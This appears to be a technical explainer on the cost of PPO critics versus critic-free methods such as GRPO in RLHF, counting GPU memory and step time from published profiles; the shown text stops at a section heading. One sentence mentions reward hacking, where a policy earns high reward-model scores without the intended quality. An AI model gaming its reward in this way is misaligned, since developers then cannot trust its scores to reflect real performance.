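# Critics versus extra samples in RLHF: GPU memory and training time

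## What does the critic do, and what replaces it when it is removed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers, usually in three stages. Developers first train a pretrained model to follow instructions by imitating written examples. They then use pairs of responses ranked by annotators to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. In the last stage, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, a rule-based verifier can replace the reward model.

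For several years, the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose method from 2017. PPO trains a second network, the critic, alongside the language model to predict the reward a response will receive. The critic is typically about as large as the language model, so it takes up considerable GPU memory and time, and it normally has no use after training. Most critic-free methods instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. These extra responses also take up memory and time, so the choice between a critic and extra samples depends largely on how much each one uses.

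### Four models and six calls

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the open-source training framework verl, describes PPO-based RLHF as a system of four networks. The actor, or policy, is the language model being trained, and it writes the responses. The critic, or value model, predicts at each token the reward that the finished response will get. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy. Training penalises the actor for drifting from this copy, because optimising the reward without such a penalty tends to make the text less coherent. The reward model, also frozen, scores finished responses.

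One training step puts these four networks through six operations, which Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, call "model function calls".

| Call | Model | Kind of computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Generation | Actor | Decoding, token by token | The responses |
| 2. Reward scoring | Reward model | One forward pass | One score per response |
| 3. Reference scoring | Reference model | One forward pass | Each token's probability under the frozen policy |
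| 4. Critic scoring | Critic | One forward pass | A predicted reward at each token |
| 5. Actor training | Actor | Forward pass, backward pass, weight update | An updated actor |
| 6. Critic training | Critic | Forward pass, backward pass, weight update | An updated critic |

Each training step updates only the actor and the critic. The reference and reward models only run forward, so the GPUs need to hold just their weights and some working space. A model being trained also needs gradients and optimizer states, so the critic needs more GPU memory than a reward model of the same size.

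The difference between call 1 and calls 2 to 4 matters just as much for training time. A forward pass over existing text can process all its tokens in parallel, but generation must produce tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. Mei and colleagues split generation into a prefill phase, a single pass over the prompt that yields the first token, and a decoding phase, which feeds each new token back in to produce the next until the response ends. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the actor therefore makes 1,000 passes in sequence, while the critic scores the same response in one. Each decoding pass also does little arithmetic for the amount of data it reads, so GPU memory speed usually limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits training.

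Removing the critic eliminates calls 4 and 6. Using a rule-based verifier removes the neural reward model from call 2. Call 3 is also optional, because many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning tasks turn off the drift penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With all three changes, the only model calls left are generation and actor training, so adding a critic doubles the number of networks from one to two.

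### Why the reward needs a baseline

The critic's first job is to supply a number to subtract from the reward. To see why anyone would want to subtract something, it helps to start from REINFORCE, the oldest and plainest policy-gradient method, which estimates the direction of improvement as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a sampled response, R is its reward, and π(y | x) is the probability the actor assigns to y. The algorithm samples a response and shifts the weights to make it more likely, in proportion to its reward.

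The formula is correct on average, but any single sample can be badly off. Suppose the actor chooses with equal probability between two responses that earn rewards of 11 and 10, and one parameter raises the odds of the better response. The factor ∇ log π is then +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse, so the estimate is 5.5 on one draw and −5 on the other. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but each estimate is at least twenty times too large in magnitude, and one has the wrong sign. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards makes the estimate 0.25 for either response (0.5 × 0.5 or −0.5 × −0.5), which removes the noise without changing the average.

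Subtracting a number from the reward does not change the average gradient, in this example or in general, as long as the number does not depend on the response being evaluated. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the expected value of ∇ log π is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. The number subtracted is called the baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. In practice, a good baseline is close to the expected reward for the prompt.

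The baseline has to be the expected reward for each specific prompt because rewards vary so much between prompts. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model and saw rewards range from −14.25 to 7.25 within one mini-batch, and still from −8.125 to 7.56 after a full epoch. They note that a request for a short story and a question about a capital city draw quite different distributions of scores. A running average of all past rewards, the baseline that needs the least computation, would penalize a good answer to a low-scoring prompt and reward a poor answer to a high-scoring one.

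### What the critic computes

In its simplest form the critic's advantage for the token at position t is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far and V(s_t) is the critic's prediction at that point. The critic learns by regression: after each batch, training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that actually came.

Because its prediction changes along the response, the critic can help assign credit to individual steps as well as supply a baseline. In an invented example, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The critic predicts 0.375 after the prompt, 0.6 after a promising first step, and 0.1 after a second step that contains an error. The third step ends in a wrong answer. Subtracting the prediction before each step from the final reward gives −0.375, −0.6 and −0.1. Using the change in prediction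 over each step instead, with the final reward as the last value, gives +0.225, −0.5 and −0.1. These changes sum to −0.375, the reward minus the first prediction, but they put most of the blame on the step with the error and give the sound first step credit.

The second calculation uses the critic's own later predictions in place of the observed reward, which is called bootstrapping. PPO normally combines the two calculations through generalized advantage estimation, in which a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the mix. At λ = 1, the advantage is just the observed reward minus the critic's prediction. Lower values reduce noise further, but they also let errors in the critic bias the gradient.

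It is doubtful that language models need bootstrapping. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on a Llama-7B model with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. They attribute this to pretraining and instruction tuning, which already concentrate the model's probability on a few plausible tokens, so the gradient has fairly low variance to begin with. The run at λ = 1 still used a learned baseline, so the experiment is evidence against bootstrapping in that setting but doesn't show whether a critic is worth having for the baseline alone.

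*DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier one.

### What the group computes

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the best-known critic-free method. For each prompt the actor writes a group of G responses, and the mean reward of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

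$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Say the actor writes eight responses to a mathematics problem and three are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0 as before. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be about 2.65, so dividing by the standard deviation strongly reinforces rare successes.

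With one reward per finished response, every token in that response receives the same advantage. A wrong answer whose first half was sound gets −0.77 throughout, where a good critic might not have penalized the first half. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the GPU time spent generating them contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. GRPO is otherwise close to PPO. It keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it moves the drift penalty from the reward into the loss.

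Two related methods estimate the baseline differently. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, takes each response's reward and subtracts the mean reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt. ReMax, from Li and colleagues, has the actor generate one extra response greedily, taking the most probable token at each position, and uses that response's reward as the baseline.

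In the example, RLOO gives a correct response 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71 and a wrong one 0 − 3/7 ≈ −0.43. Leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient unbiased. RLOO's advantages are exactly 8/7 of the plain differences from the group mean, so the main difference from GRPO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under ReMax, correct and wrong responses get 1 and 0 if the greedy response is wrong, or 0 and −1 if it is right. ReMax needs only one additional response per prompt but uses it only as a baseline, whereas RLOO and GRPO use every response both to compute baselines and to train the actor.

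### Prompts, groups and batches

In one actor update, P is the number of prompts, G is the number of responses per prompt, and B = P × G is the total number of responses. PPO can work with G = 1 because the critic supplies the baseline. GRPO and RLOO need at least two responses per prompt and in practice use more. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used P = 32 and G = 16, so B = 512. To save time, the system generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches of 512.

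"More samples" can therefore mean more responses in total or only more responses per prompt. If P is fixed, going from PPO with one response per prompt to GRPO with sixteen multiplies the responses to generate and train on by sixteen. If B is fixed, the number of responses stays the same, but each update covers fewer prompts. For example, 512 responses cover 512 prompts in PPO but only 32 in GRPO. Comparisons between the two methods are easy to misread when they don't make clear which quantity is fixed.

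Replacing the critic with a group mean removes one trained network but requires more responses per prompt. The critic applies what it learned from earlier prompts to new ones and can estimate the value of a partial response, but this helps only if its estimates are accurate. The group mean needs no training and is unbiased, but it uses no information from other prompts, and its precision depends on the size of the group. With a true success rate of 0.375, the mean of eight responses has a standard error of about 0.17. Using 64 responses reduces this to 0.06 but requires eight times as much generation.

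Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that drawing extra samples was clearly better than training a critic for RLHF. They reasoned that critics are useful when the environment is random or simulation is slow, whereas in RLHF a model below 7 billion parameters took at most ten seconds to generate a response. The argument was fair for chat, but the point about speed holds less well now. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) train agents that work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens of context, and an extra sample of that kind is no longer quick to generate.

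### From PPO to critic-free methods, and partly back

Early RLHF pipelines relied mostly on PPO. *ReMax* (October 2023), *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) and *Back to Basics* (February 2024) proposed dropping the critic. Critic-free training became widespread after January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* showed that GRPO with rule-based rewards raised a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them prone to reward hacking (high scores without the quality the score should measure), but still used them for general helpfulness and safety.

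The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, for most of the replications it covers, including Skywork-OR1, Light-R1 and DeepScaleR. VC-PPO, a PPO variant that keeps the critic, is an exception. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community "largely abandoned critics", and that people cited memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates as reasons.

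Several later methods use a critic again. Wei and colleagues cite VAPO (2025) and SAO (2026), which report strong results against GRPO at batch sizes of 512 and 128, and Asymmetric PPO (2026), which uses small critics. They also cite SPPO, which needs only one value per response and one response per prompt, and SAPO, whose critic shares most of its network with the actor. In their own experiments, which include more than 1,200 training runs, PPO does better mainly at small batch sizes.

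## How much GPU memory does each of the four models take?

Wei and colleagues list memory among the reasons people gave for abandoning critics, and the usual claim is that removing the critic halves memory use. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits GRPO with "roughly halving memory and compute". *MemFactory* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents that manage their own memory, says that a critic as large as the actor "effectively doubles the training memory footprint".

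We can check most of this by counting bytes. By this count, dropping a critic the size of the actor saves between 44% and 50% of the memory the models occupy, depending on which other models are in the run. GPUs also hold a lot of other data, so the percentage saved in practice is smaller.

### Sixteen bytes for a trained parameter, two for a frozen one

The standard count of memory per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory. It assumes the Adam optimizer and mixed-precision training, in which the model computes with 16-bit numbers and the optimizer with 32-bit numbers. Under these assumptions, training stores five numbers for each parameter.

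| Stored for each parameter | Precision | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, used in forward and backward passes | 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient | 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight | 32-bit | 4 |
| First moment (running average of the gradient) | 32-bit | 4 |
| Second moment (running average of the squared gradient) | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Adam uses the two moments to set a separate step size for every parameter. Without the 32-bit master copy, training would stall at the small learning rates used in RLHF. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam moves a weight by roughly that amount per step. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 and rounding gives back the old weight. The 32-bit copy is precise enough to accumulate these small steps, and the optimizer updates the 16-bit weights from it.

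Rajbhandari and colleagues illustrate the total with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its 16-bit weights take 3 GB, but training it takes at least 24 GB before the GPU has processed any text.

A frozen model, such as the reward model, needs only 2 bytes per parameter to store its weights. A trained critic of the same size needs 16 bytes per parameter, or eight times as much memory.

The usual count of 16 bytes per parameter depends on the training setup. Sheng and colleagues kept gradients in 32 bits in their experiments, which brings the count to 18 bytes. The count is lower for optimizers that store coarser statistics than Adam, and for training small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the full weights.

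### A 7B actor with a 7B critic

If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the actor and the critic take 7 × 16 = 112 GB each, and the reference and reward models take 7 × 2 = 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, or 140 GB (44% less) without the critic. The reference and reward models, which are frozen, hold half the parameters but take only 11% of the memory.

The critic's 112 GB is a larger share of total memory in runs that omit the reward model, or both the reward and reference models.

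| Models besides the critic | With critic | Without critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, reference model, reward model | 252 GB | 140 GB | 44% |
| Actor, reference model | 238 GB | 126 GB | 47% |
| Actor only | 224 GB | 112 GB | 50% |

So "half" is exact only when the run has no networks besides the actor and critic, and it is a slight exaggeration for the classic four-model system.

Some published comparisons reach a 50% memory saving by removing two models at once. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 18 bytes per trained parameter and lists 280 GB for PPO on a 7B model against 140 GB for GRPO. Only the PPO figure includes a reward model, although either method can run with or without one. Removing only the critic would leave 154 GB, a saving of 45%. The other 14 GB of the difference comes from the reward model.

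### What the count leaves out

Rajbhandari and colleagues call the memory counted so far "model states". Most of the time, the largest other use of memory is activations, the intermediate results that a forward pass stores so that the backward pass can compute gradients. Activation memory grows with the amount of text processed at once. For the 1.5B GPT-2 model, with 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take about 60 GB, two and a half times as much as the model states. Checkpointing, which stores only some of the activations and recomputes the others when needed, reduces this to about 8 GB but adds a third more computation.

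Temporary buffers and memory fragmentation are smaller items but harder to predict. Training code often copies all gradients into a single temporary buffer before exchanging them between GPUs, and for the same model this buffer can take 6 GB. Memory can also fragment into pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

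In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that PPO with a 7B Llama model and one sample per batch needs 111.8 GB per GPU for the models and 101.3 GB for activations. They considered full PPO too resource-intensive to run, so they scaled these figures up from less demanding configurations, but the estimates suggest that activations can take nearly as much memory as the models. The paper also puts PPO's memory at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. Counting only bytes per parameter would give 252 GB for PPO and 112 GB for supervised fine-tuning, a factor of 2.25.

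During training, the actor's output can take much more memory than the critic's, even when the two models have the same number of parameters. At every position, the actor produces a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a single response of 4,096 tokens yields about 614 million logits, which take up 2.5 GB in 32-bit precision. Training code can process the logits in pieces to avoid holding them all at once. The critic's output layer produces only one number per position, so the same response yields 4,096 numbers, which take up about 16 KB.

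For generation, an inference engine such as vLLM usually divides the actor's weights among GPUs differently from the training code, so it often needs a second 16-bit copy. That copy takes another 14 GB for a 7B model, though some frameworks move it to CPU memory during training. With the copy included, dropping the critic saves 42% of the memory in the four-model system and 47% when there are only an actor and a critic. The engine also keeps a KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of every token in every unfinished response. This cache can be given all the remaining GPU memory, as Sheng and colleagues did in one experiment. In such a system, removing the critic may not lower memory use at all, because the cache can expand into the freed space and let the engine generate more responses at the same time.

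Removing the critic leaves most of these items in place. It eliminates the critic's activations, but this may not lower peak memory. If the actor and critic take turns on the same GPUs, the system can release the actor's activations before computing the critic's, so the peak depends on whichever model needs more memory.

### Dividing the total among GPUs

No single GPU in common use holds 252 GB, so training systems spread the models across several GPUs. In plain data parallelism, every GPU keeps a complete copy of the training state and processes a different part of the batch. ZeRO, the method Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed, removes this duplication in three stages. In their example of a 7.5B model on 64 GPUs, the full training state takes 120 GB on each GPU. Splitting the master weights and moments across the GPUs reduces this to 31.4 GB, also splitting the gradients reduces it to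 16.6 GB, and splitting the 16-bit weights too reduces it to 1.9 GB. The last stage increases communication by half because each GPU must fetch the weights it lacks whenever it needs them.

Applied in full to all four models of the 7B example, the same division gives the following amounts per GPU.

| Number of GPUs | With critic | Without critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 GB | 70 GB | 56 GB |
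| 4 | 63 GB | 35 GB | 28 GB |
| 8 | 31.5 GB | 17.5 GB | 14 GB |
| 64 | 3.94 GB | 2.19 GB | 1.75 GB |

Removing the critic saves 44% of the memory in every row, but how much that matters depends on the number of GPUs. On two 80 GB GPUs, the four models do not fit, but the three without the critic do, leaving 10 GB per GPU for everything else. On four GPUs, the critic reduces the space left for activations and generation from 45 GB to 17 GB per GPU, which may force smaller batches. On 64, it takes up about 2% of each GPU's memory. Memory is therefore a strong reason to drop the critic for someone with a few GPUs, but a rather weak one for a laboratory with hundreds, unless the laboratory's models are correspondingly larger.

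The generation copy does not shrink in the same way. Sheng and colleagues ran a 7B model on 16 GPUs and found that splitting it between two GPUs for generation, instead of eight, cut generation time by 60.3%. With a two-way split, each GPU holds 7 GB of generation weights regardless of cluster size. On 64 GPUs, that is four times the critic's share per GPU.

### Prediction and measurement

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the count directly. Its method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), freezes a critic that ordinary PPO has already trained and uses the critic's predictions as both the baseline and the reward. The paper compares RFPO with PPO that continues to train the critic. The actor and critic had 4 billion parameters each and were fully divided among eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The PPO run took its rewards from a rule-based verifier, and neither run had a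 drift penalty, so the actor and critic were the only networks.

RFPO freezes the critic but keeps it in memory and runs it forward on every response. Freezing removes the critic's gradients, master weights and optimizer moments, which take up 14 of its 16 bytes per parameter. For a critic with 4 billion parameters, this frees 56 GB, or 7.0 GB on each of the eight GPUs. The measurements came from runs that processed similar numbers of tokens per step, 3.87 and 3.79 million.

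| Memory per GPU | Critic trained | Critic frozen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states, predicted | 16.0 GB | 9.0 GB | 7.0 GB (44%) |
| Peak reserved memory, measured | 32.4 GB | 23.0 GB | 9.4 GB (29%) |
| Peak allocated memory, measured | 22.0 GB | 18.9 GB | 3.1 GB (14%) |

Allocated memory is the memory the program's data occupy at a given moment. Reserved memory also includes blocks that PyTorch, the underlying software library, has finished using but keeps for later, so it is closer to the amount the GPU must provide.

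Reserved memory fell by 2.4 GB more than the count predicts. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to activations that no longer need to be stored for the critic's backward pass. That is plausible, but the 2.4 GB is the remainder after subtracting the prediction, and they do not report a separate measurement of it.

Allocated memory fell by less than half of the predicted amount, and the paper does not explain why. Subtracting the predicted model states from the allocated peaks leaves 6.0 GB for everything else with a trained critic and 9.9 GB with a frozen one. Freezing a network should not make the rest of the system need more memory, so the PPO run probably did not hold all of its predicted model states at its peak. One likely reason is that the prediction counts gradients for both networks at once, while a system that updates them in turn can discard one set before creating the other.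 That would explain about 1 GB of the 3.9 GB shortfall. The close match for reserved memory is therefore weaker evidence for the 16-byte count than it first appears.

Removing this critic entirely would also free its remaining weights, which take 1 GB per GPU. If reserved memory fell by another 1 GB as a result, the total reduction would be 10.4 GB, or 32%, compared with the 50% expected from parameter count for the same two-network system. A correct figure for the reduction in model states can therefore be well above the memory reduction a user sees. This is one experiment at one model size, and longer responses or larger batches per GPU would change the proportion.

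### Critics larger or smaller than the actor

These percentages assume that the critic is the same size as the actor, which is common but not required. In RLHF with a learned reward model, the critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, as Santacroce and colleagues describe, so those two are the same size. When a verifier supplies the reward, there is no reward model to copy, but developers can start the critic from the actor's weights and add a new output layer, as Li and colleagues did.

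Sheng and colleagues note that a 7B actor can be paired with a 70B critic and a 70B reward model, because larger critics and reward models are expected to align the actor better. The critic then takes 1,120 GB, ten times as much as the actor. With a 7B reference model, the four models take 1,386 GB, and removing the critic cuts this by 81%, to 266 GB. They tested a less extreme version, with a 13B actor and reference model and a 70B critic and reward model. By the same count, the critic takes 1,120 of 1,494 GB, or 75%. On 128 GPUs, the fastest arrangement they found reserved 64 for the critic.

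A small critic with 1 billion parameters needs 16 GB, which would raise the total for a 7B actor with its reference and reward models from 140 to 156 GB. Dropping the critic would save 10%, about as much as dropping the reference model.

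## How much time does the critic add to a training step?

A critic as large as the actor accounts for about half of the computation outside generation. Its share of the whole training step is smaller, because the step also includes generation, which takes the same time with or without a critic. In timings from two research groups, critics of this size took 17% to 32% of the step.

### Counting operations

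The usual estimate of computation uses the number of parameters in the model, P (not prompts, in this section), and the number of tokens in the batch, T. For each token, a forward pass multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter per token, or about 2PT in total. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations because each layer must compute gradients for both its weights and its inputs, so the two passes together take about 6PT. The estimate leaves out attention between tokens, which takes more computation as the text gets longer but adds about the same amount to an actor and a critic of equal size.

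*Unlocking the Critic* (Li et al.) applies this estimate to PPO with a rule-based verifier and no drift penalty. Outside generation, training takes 6PT each for the actor and the critic, and the critic's predictions take another 2PT. The actor also makes a forward pass over the finished responses, which takes 2PT, to compute the "old log-probabilities". PPO's clipping uses these to compare each token's current probability with its probability when the actor generated it. The total is 16PT, of which the critic accounts for 8PT.

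Other setups change the total more than they change the critic's share. Activation recomputation, or checkpointing, raises the compute needed to train each network from 6PT to 8PT. A reference model and a neural reward model of the same size each add 2PT.

| Setup | All models | Critic | Critic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic only | 16PT | 8PT | 50% |
| With activation recomputation | 20PT | 10PT | 50% |
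| With a reference model | 18PT | 8PT | 44% |
| With a reference model and recomputation | 22PT | 10PT | 45% |
| With reference and reward models | 20PT | 8PT | 40% |

Wei and colleagues count fewer passes when they estimate the GPU time of an efficient implementation. They take the old log-probabilities from the inference engine, which already computes them during generation, and the critic's predictions from the forward pass of critic training. This removes both scoring passes, so the total falls to 12PT and the critic's part to 6PT, still half of it.

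### A measured step

Li and colleagues also timed each part of a step in the PPO run whose memory they measured. The run trained two Qwen3-4B models with verl on eight A100 GPUs. Each step used 128 prompts with 8 responses each, capped at 5,120 tokens per response. The times are medians over 300 steps.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 181 | 31% |
| Old log-probabilities | 43 | 7% |
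| Critic's predictions | 38 | 7% |
| Advantages and copying weights to the inference engine | 6 | 1% |
| Actor training | 160 | 27% |
| Critic training | 151 | 26% |
| Whole step | 582 | |

The timings agree well with the operation count. The critic's two passes took 189 seconds, or 48% of the 392 seconds that the two networks spent on scoring and training. The run used activation recomputation, so training a network should take four times as long as a forward pass. The measured ratios were 3.7 for the actor and 4.0 for the critic. The critic was slightly faster than the actor in both passes, probably because its output layer is much smaller.

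Removing the critic would save 189 seconds per step and leave 393 seconds, a reduction of 32%. The critic therefore adds 48% to the time of a step without one. Over 300 steps, total GPU time would fall from 388 to 262 GPU-hours. These savings are calculated from the profile; Li and colleagues did not time a critic-free run here. The calculation adds no time for extra generation because this PPO run already sampled eight responses per prompt, enough for a group baseline.

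Freezing the critic cut the measured step time by 161 seconds, or 28%, to 421 seconds. Skipping the critic's training saved 151 of those seconds. Most of the rest came from slightly faster generation and actor training, on batches with about 2% fewer tokens. Computing the frozen critic's predictions still took 37 seconds.

In a second pair of runs, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, longer responses reduced the saving from freezing the critic. Critic training took 134 of the 490 seconds in the PPO step, or 27%, but the step with a frozen critic was only 19% shorter, at 395 seconds. The actor in the frozen-critic run wrote longer responses, so generation took 162 seconds instead of 135. The critic's training time in a profile therefore matches the time saved only if the responses stay the same length.

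### Why removing half the training work does not halve the step

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, the same as scoring it. But in the 5,120-token run, the actor took 181 seconds to generate the responses and only 43 seconds to process the same text in a single forward pass. With recomputation, generation accounts for about 9% of the operations in the step (2PT of 22PT) but 31% of the time. Removing the critic eliminates only operations that GPUs carry out faster than generation.

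*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides the time of a PPO or GRPO step into generation, assessment and training, and describes generation as the primary bottleneck in wall-clock time because it is sequential. In the 5,120-token run, however, training the two networks still took longer than generation, at 311 seconds compared with 181.

If the critic takes half of the time outside generation, it accounts for 35% of the time of a PPO step when generation takes 30%, 25% when generation takes 50%, and 10% when generation takes 80%.

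Timings by Mei and colleagues show this effect with the critic's work held constant. They ran PPO with four Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters each on 16 H100 GPUs, using 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The models took turns using all 16 GPUs, so the critic's time added directly to the step, which would not be true if the actor and critic ran at the same time on separate GPUs. The critic took 6.8 seconds to make its predictions and 24.3 seconds to train, for a total of 31.1 seconds of the 122.6-second step.

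CUDA graphs launch a recorded sequence of GPU operations together. Without them, generation in the same setup took 104.6 seconds instead of 44.2. The critic still took 31.1 seconds, so its share of the step fell from 25% to 17%.

| Actor and critic | Generation | Critic | Whole step | Critic's share | Time added to a critic-free step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B and 4B, Li and colleagues | 181 s | 189 s | 582 s | 32% | 48% |
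| 7B and 7B, Mei and colleagues | 44.2 s | 31.1 s | 122.6 s | 25% | 34% |
| 7B and 7B, slower generation | 104.6 s | 31.1 s | 183.0 s | 17% | 20% |
| 70B and 7B, Mei and colleagues | 241.8 s | 48.2 s | 546.8 s | 9% | 10% |

Mei and colleagues' system included a reference model and a reward model, and it took the old log-probabilities from generation. The critic accounts for 8PT of the 18PT operations in that setup, or 44%. It also took 44% of the measured time spent on calls other than generation.

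A critic much smaller than the actor saves a lot of time, but not in proportion to its size, so the count is less accurate. With a 70B actor on 128 GPUs, a 7B critic should by the count take about 9% of the time outside generation, but it took 17%. Training the critic took 22% as long as training the actor, although it had about a tenth of the parameters. Mei and colleagues find that spreading a model over too many GPUs adds communication and synchronisation, and this probably slows a 7B model more than a 70B one.

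Longer responses also tend to reduce the critic's share. In Li and colleagues' PPO runs, generation took 34% longer with a cap of 5,120 tokens than with a cap of 4,096, while critic training took only 13% longer. The critic's share tends to be even smaller for agents that work over many turns. In Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks, generation takes about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours. If a critic used as many GPU-hours as the other 20%, it would add 20% to GRPO's total, so GRPO would use 17% less compute than PPO.

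They estimate GRPO's saving at 18–29% for the largest batch size, depending on the PPO variant. A saving above 17% is unsurprising, because their GRPO runs also skip actor training on groups whose responses all received the same reward.

A lighter critic can add less time. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) logged the time of each stage and found that computing a learned critic's features and fitting it added about a quarter to the training time of ordinary GRPO. A critic that uses only the prompt added about a tenth. Ordinary GRPO spent most of its time on updates in these runs, so slow generation cannot explain the small increases.

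### Several passes over each batch

The profiles so far assume that the actor and critic train on each response once, but PPO can reuse a batch. The standard loop described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) generates a batch, computes the advantages once, and then makes K passes over the data, updating both networks in each pass. The networks learn more from each response this way, but the training work for both is multiplied by K.

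With K passes, the count outside generation becomes (4 + 12K)PT, and the critic still accounts for half of it. But the critic's share of the whole step rises, because the system generates the responses only once. For the 5,120-token profile, four passes would lengthen the step from 582 to about 1,515 seconds. The critic would take 642 of those seconds, or 42%, and generation's share would fall to 12%.

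Splitting a batch into mini-batches adds weight updates but, unlike repeated passes over the data, does not multiply the training work. Mei and colleagues divide their 512 sequences into eight mini-batches, which gives eight weight updates in one pass over the data. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, each PPO step generates 1,280 trajectories, splits them into mini-batches of 64 and goes through them four times, for 80 updates. If the critic also makes all four passes, the training work is four times that of a single pass.

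Li and colleagues found that making more than one update per batch often made training unstable. Of their 29 runs that did this, 23 failed, meaning that the randomness of the actor's choices either collapsed or grew out of control. Only 8 of the 45 runs with a single update failed. The runs also differed in their starting models, length caps and rewards, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it led them to use one update per batch. Wei and colleagues tried one and two critic passes per batch and settled on one.

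A system that makes only one update per batch can also skip both scoring passes, because the forward passes of training produce the same old log-probabilities and critic predictions. In the 5,120-token profile, this would shorten the PPO step from 582 to about 501 seconds. The critic would then take 151 seconds, or 30% of the step, so this change would speed up PPO without changing the critic's share much.

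### Warm-up before the actor learns

A new critic often needs some training before its predictions are useful to the actor. Li and colleagues used rewards of 0 or 1, but their critic's average prediction started at −5.5 and took about 20 steps to reach the average reward. They therefore trained only the critic for the first 30 steps.

A warm-up step skips actor training but still needs generation and both of the critic's passes. At the speeds in the 5,120-token profile, it would take about 422 seconds. Thirty such steps would use 28 GPU-hours, adding 7% to a 300-step PPO run. The actual warm-up used half as many responses per step and a higher length cap, so this is only a rough estimate.

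Wei and colleagues instead pretrain the critic separately, on responses from the starting policy. This takes 3,200 responses and about 0.5 GPU-hours for mathematics, and 16,000 trajectories and about 50 GPU-hours for terminal agents. They leave these GPU-hours out of their compute comparisons because all PPO runs in a setting share the same pretrained critic.

For someone who trains only one model, all of the critic's pretraining time counts toward that run. A terminal-agent run with 128 trajectories per update takes an estimated 91 GPU-hours with one of the PPO variants, so pretraining would add 55%. With 2,048 trajectories per update, the same pretraining would add only about 3%, assuming that the run's GPU-hours grow in proportion to the batch.

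## How do OpenRLHF, verl and other frameworks change the critic's cost?

A critic needs roughly the same total memory and computation in any training framework, but frameworks differ in how they assign models to GPUs, the order in which they run them, and whether they move waiting models to CPU memory. Depending on these choices, removing a critic the size of the actor can shorten a training step by a tenth or by nearly a third. Such a critic can take up half of the models' GPU memory or add almost nothing to peak GPU memory.

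Many open-source runs use OpenRLHF or verl, the public version of HybridFlow. OpenRLHF combines existing tools, using vLLM to generate the responses, DeepSpeed to train the models, and Ray to assign the work to GPUs (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

### One PPO step, placed three ways

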